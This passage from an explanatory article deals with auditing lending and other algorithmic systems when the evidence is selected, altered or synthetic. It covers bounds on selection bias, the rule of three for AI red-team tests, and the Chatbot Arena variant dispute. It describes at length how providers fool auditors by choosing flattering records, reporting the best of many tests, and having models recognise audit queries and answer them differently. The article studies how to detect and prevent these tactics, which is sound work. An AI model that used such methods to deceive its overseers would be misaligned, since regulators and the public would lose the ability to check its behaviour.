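true rate = r / (λ + (1 − λ) × r)

For group B, it gives 40.8 to 73.4 percent. The gap therefore lies between about −30.6 points (42.9 − 73.4, computed before rounding) and about +34.2 points (75 − 40.8). If λ can take any value, the formula allows any true rate between 0 and 100 percent, so an auditor can't tell from the file alone how selective the lender was.

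The extremes arise only when the lender favored approvals in one group and refusals in the other. If it favored approvals or refusals by the same factor in both groups, up to a factor of two, the gap would stay between 1.6 and 2.1 points. Selection that differs between the groups can therefore mislead an auditor more than selection that is the same in both, and it is also the kind a lender would use to hide a disparity.

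The auditor can also calculate how strong the selection would have to be to change the verdict. The file's ratio is 0.97, but the true ratio could be below 0.8 if approved applications from group B were about 1.26 times as likely to be disclosed as refused ones, and the reverse were true in group A. A reader may find it easier to judge whether a factor of 1.26 is plausible than to judge a range of 65 points.

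One way to defend a limit of two is to measure the factor in a case where both the disclosed file and the full log are available, such as an earlier year. A guessed limit can easily be wrong. In the example where the lender disclosed only people with long credit histories, approved applicants from group B were 2.08 times as likely to be in the file as refused ones, even though the lender had not selected on approval. A limit of two would have ruled out group B's true approval rate.

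Known totals can also narrow the range. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) does this with facts about the whole population, such as response rates and averages. Suppose the lender's accounts show 5,250 approvals among all 10,000 applicants. This total alone hardly narrows the range of possible gaps, because the auditor doesn't know how the approvals divide between the groups. Together with the limit of two, it cuts the range to between −19.3 and +23.3 points.

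Knowing how values are usually distributed can also rule out extremes. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities*, estimated the average mathematics score that Aymara students in northern Chile would have had if all of them had taken a national test. They allowed some students to be up to nine times as likely as others to take it, which gave a range of 410 to 591 for the average. Assuming the scores were symmetric around the average narrowed the range to between 426 and 578. An auditor might use this approach for interest rates or credit scores, but it offers little for yes-or-no approvals, whose distribution has no comparable shape.

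The reason some records are missing also matters. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden, 2021) explains that a selective sample is harmless if known background characteristics fully account for the selection and the auditor knows how common those characteristics are in the population. If the lender over-represented older applicants and did nothing else, the auditor could correct for age, but would have to know that age was the only factor. The paper also describes how to add records to a selective sample until it is representative, keeping as many of the original ones as possible.

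A small random sample of the withheld records is more convincing than any of these assumptions. Suppose the auditor samples 100 of them from each group and finds 60 approvals in group A and 42 in group B. Combining these 200 records with the file gives an estimated gap of 14.8 percentage points, give or take 10.9. The auditor can conclude that group B is approved less often, which the 2,000 chosen records could not establish.

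| What the auditor knows or assumes | Range for the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Chance picked the 2,000 records | −2.3 to +6.3 (95 percent interval) |
| The lender picked them, plus 200 random records from the rest | +3.9 to +25.7 (95 percent interval) |
| Selection by a factor of two at most, and total approvals | −19.3 to +23.3 |
| Selection by a factor of two at most | −30.6 to +34.2 |
| Total approvals only | −78.2 to +79.0 |
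| Nothing about the unseen records | −79.6 to +80.4 |

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." In this example, only the narrowest range misses the true gap of 15 points, because its assumption is false.

When the range includes both compliance and violation, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test in which the null hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that the lender complies, a wide range doesn't rebut that presumption, so the lender benefits from withholding records. If the lender has to prove compliance, withholding records hurts its case.

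### When the auditor finds no failures

When a harm is rare, the auditor often finds no cases and has to interpret that result. Suppose the lender's system occasionally confuses an applicant with someone of the same name and uses the wrong credit file. The auditor checks 300 random applications and finds no such case.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in 300 cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit for n cases is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the lender, zero failures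 in 300 cases is still compatible with almost 100 failures among 10,000 applicants.

The rule assumes that the auditor would recognize a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers told that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The cases must also be roughly independent and resemble those in real use, as Kaur (2026) notes about AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.57 percent. Even if real harmful requests resembled those prompts, that would allow up to 5,700 harmful answers per million requests. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language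 Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling draws harmful answers from models that had seemed safe, so one harmless answer to a prompt does not show that the model will always answer it safely.

None of this arithmetic applies if the lender chose the 300 cases. The lender could have checked all 10,000 applications and left out every failure, so without an assumption about how it chose, the auditor can conclude only that at most 9,700 contain the error. The lender would have to disclose 9,900 clean records to lower that limit to 1 percent, the same limit the auditor got from 300 random ones.

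The rule of three is still partly usable if there is a limit on how selectively cases were disclosed. If a clean case was at most k times as likely to be disclosed as a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to roughly 3k/n, as long as the result is small. With 300 disclosed cases, no failures among them, and a k of 10, the exact limit is about 9 percent. Drug regulators face a related problem when a side effect first appears in voluntary reports after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using these reports to state how common the side effect is, and the preferred method is to apply the rule of three to the patients in the trials.

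### Why a fault counts for more than a clean result

How strongly a result supports one explanation over another depends on how much more likely it is under the first. Suppose a faulty version of the lender's system makes the name error in 1 percent of cases and a sound version never does. A random sample of 300 cases would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time if the system were faulty and every time if it were sound, so a clean sample favors the sound system by about 20 to 1. If the lender removes all the errors before handing over the file, the file will be clean whichever system produced it, so a clean file favors neither. But if an error remains in the file, the auditor knows that the system makes errors, however the lender chose the cases.

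The same reasoning applies to the approval gap if the auditor can assume which way the selection biased it. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, assumed limits on the accuracy of COVID-19 tests and that infected people were at least as likely as others to get tested, without specifying how much more likely. These assumptions were enough to conclude that the infection was much deadlier than influenza in Italy by mid-April 2020. Likewise, if the lender's choices did nothing to make it look worse, the gap in its file is a minimum, apart from sampling error. A gap of 10 points in the file would be strong evidence of a true gap of at least 10, but a file with no gap would not show whether there is a true gap.

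The way data is selected can create an apparent fault. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of applicants in both groups, but sends the auditor a file that its staff compiled for handling appeals, in which refused applicants from group B are twice as likely to be included as other applicants. The file would show a 43 percent approval rate for group B, and so a 17-point gap between the groups when there is none. A fault in curated data is therefore strong evidence only if the auditor has good reason to think that the selection did not create it. Even a genuine failure proves only that failures happen, and the auditor cannot tell from it how often they do.

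A curated sample is usually weaker evidence than a random one, but it can be stronger depending on who selected it. If a critic of the lender collects the 300 applications most likely to contain the name error and the auditor finds none, that is more reassuring than finding none in 300 random applications.

Kaur describes another exception, which applies to random tests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of prompts, and an auditor tries 520. The auditor should expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate and about three at the lower. A clean result, with no harmful answers, favors the lower rate by almost 14 to 1. A single harmful answer also favors the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because one is fewer than expected at either rate. If the possible rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, a clean result favors the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and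 one harmful answer favors the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1. So for common harms, a clean random test can be stronger evidence than a single failure.

### After the audit

Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which examine past behavior, from prospective ones, which test a system before release or on situations that haven't yet arisen. A sample from last year's log supports only claims about past behavior, unless the auditor assumes that next year's model and applicants will be similar.

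Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that thorough audits can take several months, long enough for the owner to change the model before the auditor reports. An earlier proposal would forbid the owner from changing the model's answers on the auditor's test cases, but Ajarra and Basu argue that this prevents almost any meaningful update. In their scheme, the owner tells the auditor what kinds of model it may switch to, and the auditor looks for those that keep the same gap between groups. A lender could then switch to one of those models without invalidating the finding, but only if its applicants stay the same.

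Applicants do change, and this can widen the gap in approval rates even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model approves 70 percent of people with permanent jobs and 30 percent of everyone else, in both groups. If 75 percent of group A and 37.5 percent of group B have permanent jobs, the approval rates are 60 and 45 percent, as in the original example. The lender then advertises to younger people, and the share of group B with permanent jobs falls to 25 percent. That group's approval rate drops to 40 percent, and the gap grows from 15 to 20 points. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée et al., 2025) describes the same problem within a single audit. If the people an auditor uses to test a platform differ from its real users, the fairness estimate can be wrong even when all the platform's answers are genuine.

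An auditor can track these changes by drawing new random samples at intervals, but small samples reveal only large shifts. With 100 applications a month from each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 14 points. Pooling a year of samples reduces the margin to about 4 points, but the lender may have replaced the model again by then.

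## Can an auditor tell that the evidence was selected or altered?

The conclusions an auditor can draw from partial data depend on how the auditee selected it, and careless selection often leaves signs. If the lender drops refused applicants from group B, the remaining ones will tend to have higher incomes than group B as a whole, and an auditor who knows the region's income statistics may notice. But a lender that expects this check can choose records that pass it. It can also run many tests and report only the best results, or have its system answer auditors differently from customers. In each case, the auditor needs outside evidence for comparison.

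### Selected records

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) describes how a dishonest company could select records without leaving obvious signs. In a crude method, the company sorts its records into four bins, by group and by decision, and takes whatever number from each bin makes the approval rates equal. The resulting file looks fair but contains an unusual mix of people. Stealthily biased sampling takes the same numbers from the bins as the crude method, but chooses the records so that the people in the file differ as little as possible from all applicants. It measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of records into another.

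An experiment tested the method on a simulated lender that favored one group. On an income scale from 0 to 1, the lender approved members of that group with incomes above 0.3 and everyone else with incomes above 0.5, so the approval rates were 70 and 50 percent. The lender then chose 200 of its 1,000 records so that about 60 percent of each group had approvals. A detector compared the incomes in those records with the incomes of 200 other applicants, using a standard test of whether two samples come from the same population. It did not have the lender's decisions on the other applicants. The test raised an alarm in about 5 percent of trials, the same as its false alarm rate for honest samples.

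The selection changed the data, but the samples were too small for the test to detect it. In the favored group, the share of people with incomes below 0.3 rose from 30 to 40 percent. With about 100 people per group on each side, the test detects only differences of about 19 percentage points or more. With 1,000, it would detect differences of about 6 points and usually catch this lender. A larger sample helps less if approval depends partly on information the detector lacks, because the lender can then find approved and refused applicants whose records look alike.

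That detector had data on who had applied but not on what the lender had decided. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a dishonest company facing a much better-informed checker. The company holds all the data and submits a sample, and the auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio from that sample alone. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator, can obtain the full data and check whether the sample represents it.

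The auditee has to find the dataset closest to its real data among those with a ratio of at least 0.8. One method weights the real records, giving more weight to approved members of the disadvantaged group and refused members of the favored group, and less to everyone else. It keeps the weights as nearly equal as the target ratio allows. The auditee then draws its sample using these weights, so every record in it is genuine. Another method replaces some records with copies of other real ones, each time choosing the swap that raises the ratio most relative to how much it changes the data. The researchers also tried altering applicants' details, but this sometimes produced impossible records, such as an applicant with an age of −1.

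They ran these methods on seven datasets. Five came from recent US census surveys, one was an older census dataset called Adult, and one was an artificial set of bank account applications, some of them fraudulent. The full data had 5,000 records for Adult and 20,000 for each of the others. The auditee submitted 10 or 20 percent of those records.

The authority used seven statistical tests. Six measured the distance between the auditee's sample and the full data, comparing either whole records or only group and decision. The authority also measured this distance for many random samples of the same size, and flagged the auditee's sample if its distance fell outside the range that covered 95 percent of them. The seventh test compared the decisions within each group. The auditee knew all seven tests, and for each target ratio it could draw 100 samples and keep the best one that passed them all.

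| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income, newer survey | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

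In three of the seven datasets, the auditee could reach the 0.8 threshold undetected even with the larger sample. Two of those started fairly close to it. The third, the bank data, started at 0.35, but only about 1 percent of its accounts were fraudulent. If the model flagged a similar share, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 flagged accounts, and swapping a few of them would change the ratio a lot while hardly changing the sample. Manipulation may therefore be especially hard to detect in audits of rare decisions. The public coverage data, by contrast, left almost no room for deception.

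Larger samples reduced the highest undetected ratio in every dataset, because a larger random sample is closer to the full data, which makes smaller distortions easier to detect. Lafargue and colleagues also tried the method from *Faking Fairness* on Adult, though it was not designed to evade these tests. It reached an undetected ratio of 0.47 with the smaller sample and failed with the larger one.

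The same thing can happen with the lender, whose true approval rates are 60 and 45 percent. A random sample of 1,000 of the 5,000 applications in each group will have a gap within about 3.9 points of the true 15 in 95 percent of draws. The file from the earlier example, with a gap of 2 points, would look wrong to anyone with the full log. But a file with 580 approvals from group A and 468 from group B has a gap of 11.2 points, which is within the normal range. Its ratio of approval rates is 0.81, while the true ratio is 0.75. If the lender had to disclose 2,500 applications from each group, the normal range would shrink to about 1.9 points either way. By adjusting both groups equally, the lender could then raise the ratio to only about 0.78.

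An authority with the full data can calculate the true ratio, so it doesn't need these tests to find out whether the lender complies. The tests help it decide whether the lender submitted a misleading sample, which is a separate offense in this set-up. It would have to be careful about accusations, because if the seven tests were independent and each wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest samples, about 30 percent of honest lenders would fail at least one. The real tests overlap, so the figure would be lower, but probably still well above 5 percent.

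The auditor cannot run any of the seven tests, because they require the full data and the auditor has only the sample. The auditor can only compare the applicants with outside statistics, as the detector in *Faking Fairness* did, or ask for more records. Lafargue and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors insist on large samples, keep the right to request more data, and avoid letting the auditee choose the sample freely.

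### Selected results

A company can also sample its records honestly but run many tests and report only the most flattering result. A dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models now called Arena, shows how much this can matter. Users compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote on which is better, and the votes are used to calculate a score for each model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and could choose which score to publish. They collected a sample of Arena's match-ups from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on Arena.

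Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each score differs from the true value only by random noise, with a standard deviation of σ. The chance that any one score is less than 2σ above the true value is about 0.977. The chance that this holds for all 27 is 0.977²⁷, or about 0.53, so there is almost an even chance that the best score is at least 2σ too high. On average, the best of 27 scores is 2.0σ above the true value, an advantage the developer gains without improving the model.

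Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the leaderboard twice under different names to see how large the noise was. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are 95 percent margins, the standard deviation σ is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high.

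LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting this noise. LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but LMArena objects that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues also give a figure of about 50 points for 20 variants, which is inconsistent with the first. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that real variants differ in quality, so choosing the best one can produce a real improvement as well as a lucky score.

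The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several variants in private. But if a developer releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. New votes help because they played no part in choosing that variant, so the luck that helped select it does not carry over.

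A lender could do the same with fairness tests. Suppose it runs 27 tests, each on 200 random applications from each group. If the true gap is 15 points and each measured gap has a standard deviation of about 5, the smallest of the 27 will be about 5 points on average. If the lender reports only that test, the records are genuine and randomly chosen and the arithmetic is correct, so an auditor couldn't tell from the report that there were 26 others. The auditor can ask for a full list of tests, but the lender might leave some out. Repeating the chosen test on a new random sample is safer, because it works even if the lender lies about how many tests it ran.

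### Altered answers

An auditor who sends test cases directly to the live system doesn't depend on the lender's files, but the system may recognize the auditor and behave differently, as Volkswagen's engine software did. Online platforms can often recognize auditors easily. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that an auditor may be identifiable by a special research interface, a connection from an address the platform has approved, or an unusual pattern of queries.

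Once the platform knows which queries come from the auditor, it can hide a gap between groups by changing very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum number of changes by multiplying the part of the gap that the platform wants to hide by the size of the smaller group in the test. If an auditor sends the lender 200 applications from each group, the lender can hide one point of the gap by changing two answers, and can cut the apparent gap from 15 points to 5 by changing 20 of the 400.

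*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* describes a way to detect altered answers. The auditor collects cases for which it already knows the right answer and keeps them secret from the platform. For a lender, these might be past borrowers whose repayment record the auditor can check elsewhere. The auditor sends these cases to the system and compares the number of wrong answers with the number expected from a good model whose answers haven't been altered. A platform that changes answers to hide a gap will usually make some correct answers wrong.

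Suppose the lender's model is correct for 85 percent of the 400 applicants, so it makes 60 mistakes. If the 20 answers the lender changed were originally correct at the same rate, the changes add 17 mistakes and correct 3, for a total of 74. An auditor who knew that an honest model would make about 60 mistakes would become suspicious. But if good models for this task make anywhere from 50 to 80 mistakes, 74 is unremarkable. Even an excellent lending model makes many mistakes, because whether someone repays a loan depends partly on later events, such as illness or losing a job. The lender can hide its changes among those mistakes.

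Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with celebrity photographs and US employment records. If no one checked its answers, a platform could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then increased the number of known cases from 100 to 5,000. The gap the platform could hide fell to almost nothing for a model that judged whether people were smiling, a relatively easy task. For another feature of the photographs and for both employment models, the platform could still hide part of the gap however many known cases the auditor used.

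The method also fails if the platform learns what the auditor expects, as mentioned earlier, or if the correct answers show no gap between the groups. In the second case, a dishonest platform that changes its model's answers to remove their gap moves them closer to the correct ones, so it looks more accurate than an honest platform. An auditor can check for this second problem in advance by calculating the gap in its own labeled cases.

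Choosing the queries more cleverly may not help either. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied a platform that answers the auditor's queries truthfully, then switches to a less fair model that gives the same answers to those queries. They proved that if the platform's models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing queries protects the auditor better than picking them at random. Large modern models come close to this condition, because they can often fit almost all their training data and still perform well on new cases.

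### Comparing the official data with what users see

An auditor can compare the answers from a platform's audit interface with those that ordinary users receive. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor who relies only on the interface cannot detect altered answers that meet the fairness threshold. More queries don't help, because the platform can alter those answers too. A second source that the platform has not altered makes detection possible, even if the two sources don't match perfectly.

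Some mismatches occur even when the platform is honest. For example, a hiring platform's audit interface might include each applicant's gender, while the public version has only a name from which the auditor must guess it, sometimes wrongly. The auditor therefore estimates how many mismatches an honest platform would produce and looks for more than that. The estimate has to come from outside sources, such as census data, because a platform that supplied it could overstate the number enough to hide its own changes.

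The researchers tested this on a simulated income model with a disparate impact ratio of 0.24 between women and men. To make the ratio appear to be at least 0.8, the simulated platform changed about a third of the unfavorable answers for women. The auditor had 750 queries and compared 127 of them with the public version, guessing gender from first names with 94 percent accuracy. The auditor caught the platform 70 percent of the time.

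During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found that data from TikTok's official research interface differed significantly from what the public could see. An auditor who finds such a difference knows that the official data is unreliable, but not whether the cause is deceit or a technical fault. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (2021) notes that search engines' official interfaces sometimes return different results from their ordinary web pages. Search results also change from moment to moment, so an auditor should collect both versions at the same time and from the same place before treating a difference as suspicious.

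Auditors collect what users see mainly through scraping, in which software copies public pages, and data donation, in which users hand over records of their own experience. Mozilla's YouTube Regrets project, for example, gathered data from volunteers about videos that YouTube had recommended to them. Of the 62 algorithm audits reviewed in *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), 30 used scraping and 16 used crowdsourcing, which includes donation.

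Scraping is only independent if the platform can't tell that an auditor is doing it. Auditors can make detection less likely by rotating their internet addresses and imitating normal browsing. Even then, a company that guesses what the auditor will look for can clean up those pages for everyone, as Meta did with its Ad Library. Auditors interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) complained that applicants for access to official interfaces often have to explain in advance what they plan to study, which gives the company time to prepare. They also complained that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for access.

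Donated data has a different weakness, because volunteers are rarely typical. People with a grievance are more likely to take part, so an auditor can't use their letters to estimate the lender's approval rates. But the auditor can still use the letters to check the lender's log. Suppose 50 applicants from group B send the auditor their refusal letters, and the auditor looks up each application in the log. If a record is missing or shows an approval, the auditor has found a fault in the log. The volunteers don't have to be typical for this check, because the auditor compares each letter only with the record of the same application. The auditor must, however, confirm that the letters are genuine and keep the volunteers' names from the lender until it has a fixed copy of the log.

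This is one of the few outside checks available for a lender, because there is no public page of loan decisions to scrape.

### Drawing the sample and testing completeness

Selection is easier to prevent than to detect. An auditor can prevent much of it by having the lender commit to its full log before the auditor chooses which records to see. The lender does this by giving the auditor a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the log. The auditor then picks record numbers at random, by a method the lender cannot predict, so the lender can't choose flattering records. Finally, the lender hands over those records, and the auditor checks them against the fingerprint to confirm that they haven't been altered since the commitment.

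A 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues proposes applying the same idea to a model's answers. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, perhaps 2,000, and the company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers using a cryptographic technique that hides from the company which ones it took. A company that wants to cheat therefore can't change only the answers the auditor will see. It has to make the whole set look fair, with a safety margin in case the auditor's random sample looks worse than the rest.

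An auditor can check for altered answers by including some cases for which it already knows the system's real answer, perhaps because it got that answer earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company has changed 5 percent of the system's answers and can't recognize the planted cases, the chance that at least one of k planted cases reveals a change is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40 percent for 10 cases and 92 percent for 50.

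On data about credit cards, criminal defendants and online hate speech, the researchers calculate that hiding the auditor's choice often roughly doubles the chance of catching a cheat. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers assume that the company makes enough changes to be sure of a high chance of passing, and fewer might be enough. In the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8 percent of cases, the chance of detection was very low even with 50 planted cases. When a group is small, the company needs to change only a few cases, so it is unlikely to change a planted one.

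A commitment locks in the log as the lender wrote it, including any omissions. If the lender deletes 313 refused applications from group B before committing, its approval rate for that group rises from 45 to 48 percent and its ratio from 0.75 to 0.80. Even a random sample from that log will support the wrong conclusion, though the lender removed only about 3 percent of all applications. The auditor has to establish separately that the log is complete.

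Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem, because they also depend on records produced by the company they are auditing. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for audits of listed companies, requires auditors who rely on such information to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. Auditors check accuracy by picking entries from the company's books and looking for the documents behind them. To check completeness, they start from documents outside the books, such as delivery notes, and look for the matching entries, because picking entries from the books could never reveal a missing one.

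An auditor of the lender could begin by comparing the number of applications in its log with the credit bureau's own count of the credit reports it requested. Lenders usually request one report for each application, so if the bureau recorded 10,000 requests for the year and the log has 9,687 applications, the lender has to explain the other 313. Withdrawn applications or duplicate requests may account for the gap, so the auditor should check the lender's explanation against individual cases. Bank statements can confirm how many loans the lender paid out, but they are less useful here because a lender that wants to look fair would delete refusals, which involve no payment.

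Matching totals are not enough, because the lender could replace the deleted refusals with invented approvals. The auditor should therefore also trace individual applications from the bureau's list to the log. If 3.13 percent of the listed applications are missing from the log, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is 0.9687¹⁰⁰, or about 4 percent, so the check would expose the lender about 96 times in 100. The auditor can also look for gaps in the application numbers and check that approvals in the log correspond to real payments.

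This check requires a record that begins earlier than the lender's log and that the lender does not control. If an automatic filter turns people away before the lender requests a credit report, they will appear in neither the log nor the bureau's list, so the two will still match. To find those people, the auditor would need records from the application website or from the applicants.

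## Do findings on synthetic or anonymized records hold for real people?

An auditor needs some real applications to check a lender's log, but the lender may not want to share any. It may cite customer privacy and instead offer artificial applicants modeled on the real ones, real applications with some fields removed, or group totals with random noise added. Any of these can lead the auditor to the wrong answer, even if the lender prepares them honestly. The risk is much greater with artificial applicants than with noisy totals.

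### How software makes a synthetic table

Software makes synthetic records by drawing new rows from a simplified model of the real ones. A table with 18 yes-or-no columns allows 262,144 combinations, far more than the lender's 10,000 applications, so the software can't estimate how common each one is. The model therefore keeps only some of the links between columns, and it may drop the one between group and outcome that a fairness audit measures.

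A Gaussian copula first converts every column to the same bell-curve scale, based on each value's rank. It then calculates one correlation for each pair of columns, draws random rows with those correlations, and converts the rows back into incomes, job types and so on. Because it stores only one number per pair, it misses patterns that involve three columns. If the lender's model gives worse results to group B only when applicants also have short credit histories, the synthetic data will show a weaker, more general pattern.

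A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial rows, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator then adjusts to make its rows harder to distinguish. This rewards rows that are plausible individually, and a refused applicant from group B is as plausible as an approved one. A wrong approval rate shows up only across many rows, so a GAN can produce convincing applicants and still get the gap in approval rates between groups wrong. CTGAN is a version for tables, and CopulaGAN combines it with the copula's rescaling of columns.

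PrivBayes builds a Bayesian network, in which each column depends directly on only a few others. It might draw an applicant's age first, then a job type that depends on age, then an income that depends on both. It adds random noise when it chooses which columns to link and when it counts how often values occur together. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. With a privacy budget (epsilon) of 0.5, including one person's record changes the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. A smaller budget means more noise. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues explain in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) that it also means simpler links, because PrivBayes uses the budget to set how complex each link can be.

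Synthetic data can hide much of a disparity if the generator omits the direct link between group and decision. Suppose 60 percent of a lender's applicants in group A and 40 percent in group B have permanent jobs. Across both groups, the lender approves 70 percent of applicants with permanent jobs and 35 percent of the rest. It also treats the groups differently within each job type, and its real approval rates are 60 percent for group A and 45 percent for group B. If the generator links group to job and job to decision, but not group to decision, the synthetic approval rates are 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 35 = 56 percent for group A and 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 35 = 49 percent for group B. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 7, and the disparate impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.88, which passes the 0.8 threshold.

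### The Oxford simulations

Zaccour and colleagues used two public datasets to measure how much these and other losses damage an audit. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and a simulated agency's model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 low-income residents of New York State, and the model predicted who had public health insurance. The agency trained its model on 70 percent of each dataset, and the auditor used the remaining 30 percent to look for racial gaps. The researchers repeated this for 100 random splits of the data.

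The main measure for parole was the statistical parity difference. For insurance, it was the average odds difference, which is the average of the gaps between groups in false positive rate and true positive rate. A 95 percent interval for each measure, calculated from the full audit data, served as the ground-truth baseline.

The auditor had one of three kinds of access:

- Group totals only, namely counts of the model's right and wrong predictions for each group.
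- Individual records, with the model's predictions or the ability to query the model.
- Individual records without the model, so that the auditor had to train a copy on 70 percent of the records and test it on the rest.

The researchers then degraded the evidence in five ways: reducing the sample, removing fields, deleting values for the disadvantaged group only, adding noise to the totals, or replacing the records with synthetic ones. The table gives the share of the auditor's estimates that fell within the baseline interval, averaged over both datasets, three fairness measures, and small and large gaps.

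| Evidence | Auditor has the model's predictions | Auditor rebuilds the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of the records | 68% | 69% |
| 3 percent of the records | 22% | 23% |
| Weakest of 18 fields missing | 60% | 25% |
| Six weakest fields missing | 26% | 24% |
| 1 percent of key values missing in one group | 72% | 25% |
| 20 percent of key values missing in one group | 6% | 21% |
| Synthetic records, depending on generator | 4–9% | 6–12% |
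| Noisy totals from the full data, budget of 0.1 | 95% | Not applicable |

Synthetic records did worst overall. With every generator, fewer than 1 percent of estimates fell within the baseline interval when the real gap was large. The copula and the two GANs produced larger gaps when the real gap was larger, but they understated it. PrivBayes suggested parity regardless of the real gap, and raising its privacy budget from 1 to 5 made almost no difference. It appeared to succeed only on the parole data with the original group labels, where over 80 percent of its estimates of the gap in true positives fell within the baseline interval. The real gap there was probably close to zero, so a method that always finds parity would have been right by coincidence.

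Noisy totals did far better because the added noise is small relative to the counts in a large group. If the lender adds noise to its counts of approvals and refusals, using the researchers' method and a privacy budget of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 applications per count. In a group of 1,000 applicants with a 60 percent approval rate, this typically moves the rate by 0.2 percentage points, much less than the 1.5 points of ordinary sampling error. In a group of 20, it would typically move the rate by 10 points.

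Zaccour and colleagues conclude that a budget of about 0.5 for 1,000 records, or 0.05 for more than 5,000, is enough to make an auditor unlikely to misread which group is worse off. But the estimates are often imprecise. With 1,000 records and a budget of 0.5, only 8 to 63 percent of them were within the baseline, depending on the dataset and the size of the gap. Much of this error probably comes from the small sample rather than the noise, since even without noise, only 20 to 23 percent of estimates from 2,000 insurance records were within the baseline. The auditor can compare only the groups for which the company provides counts.

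Small samples also caused errors. When the true statistical parity difference was −0.07, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 records and in 25 percent of samples of 500. An auditor who has to rebuild the model needs even more data, because most of the records are used to train the copy. For parole, the auditor would have needed about 160 percent more records to get 90 percent of estimates within the baseline.

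The effect of missing fields depends on where the predictions come from. If the lender's file records the decision its model made on each application, removing income or address from the file doesn't change the measured gap. Missing fields distort the measured gap when the auditor feeds the incomplete records back into the model or trains a copy on them. The insurance estimates became unreliable after the researchers removed only two or three of the least important fields, and the parole estimates after five to seven. Where the real gap was large, missing fields made it look smaller. A lender that removes fields to protect privacy should leave the recorded decisions in.

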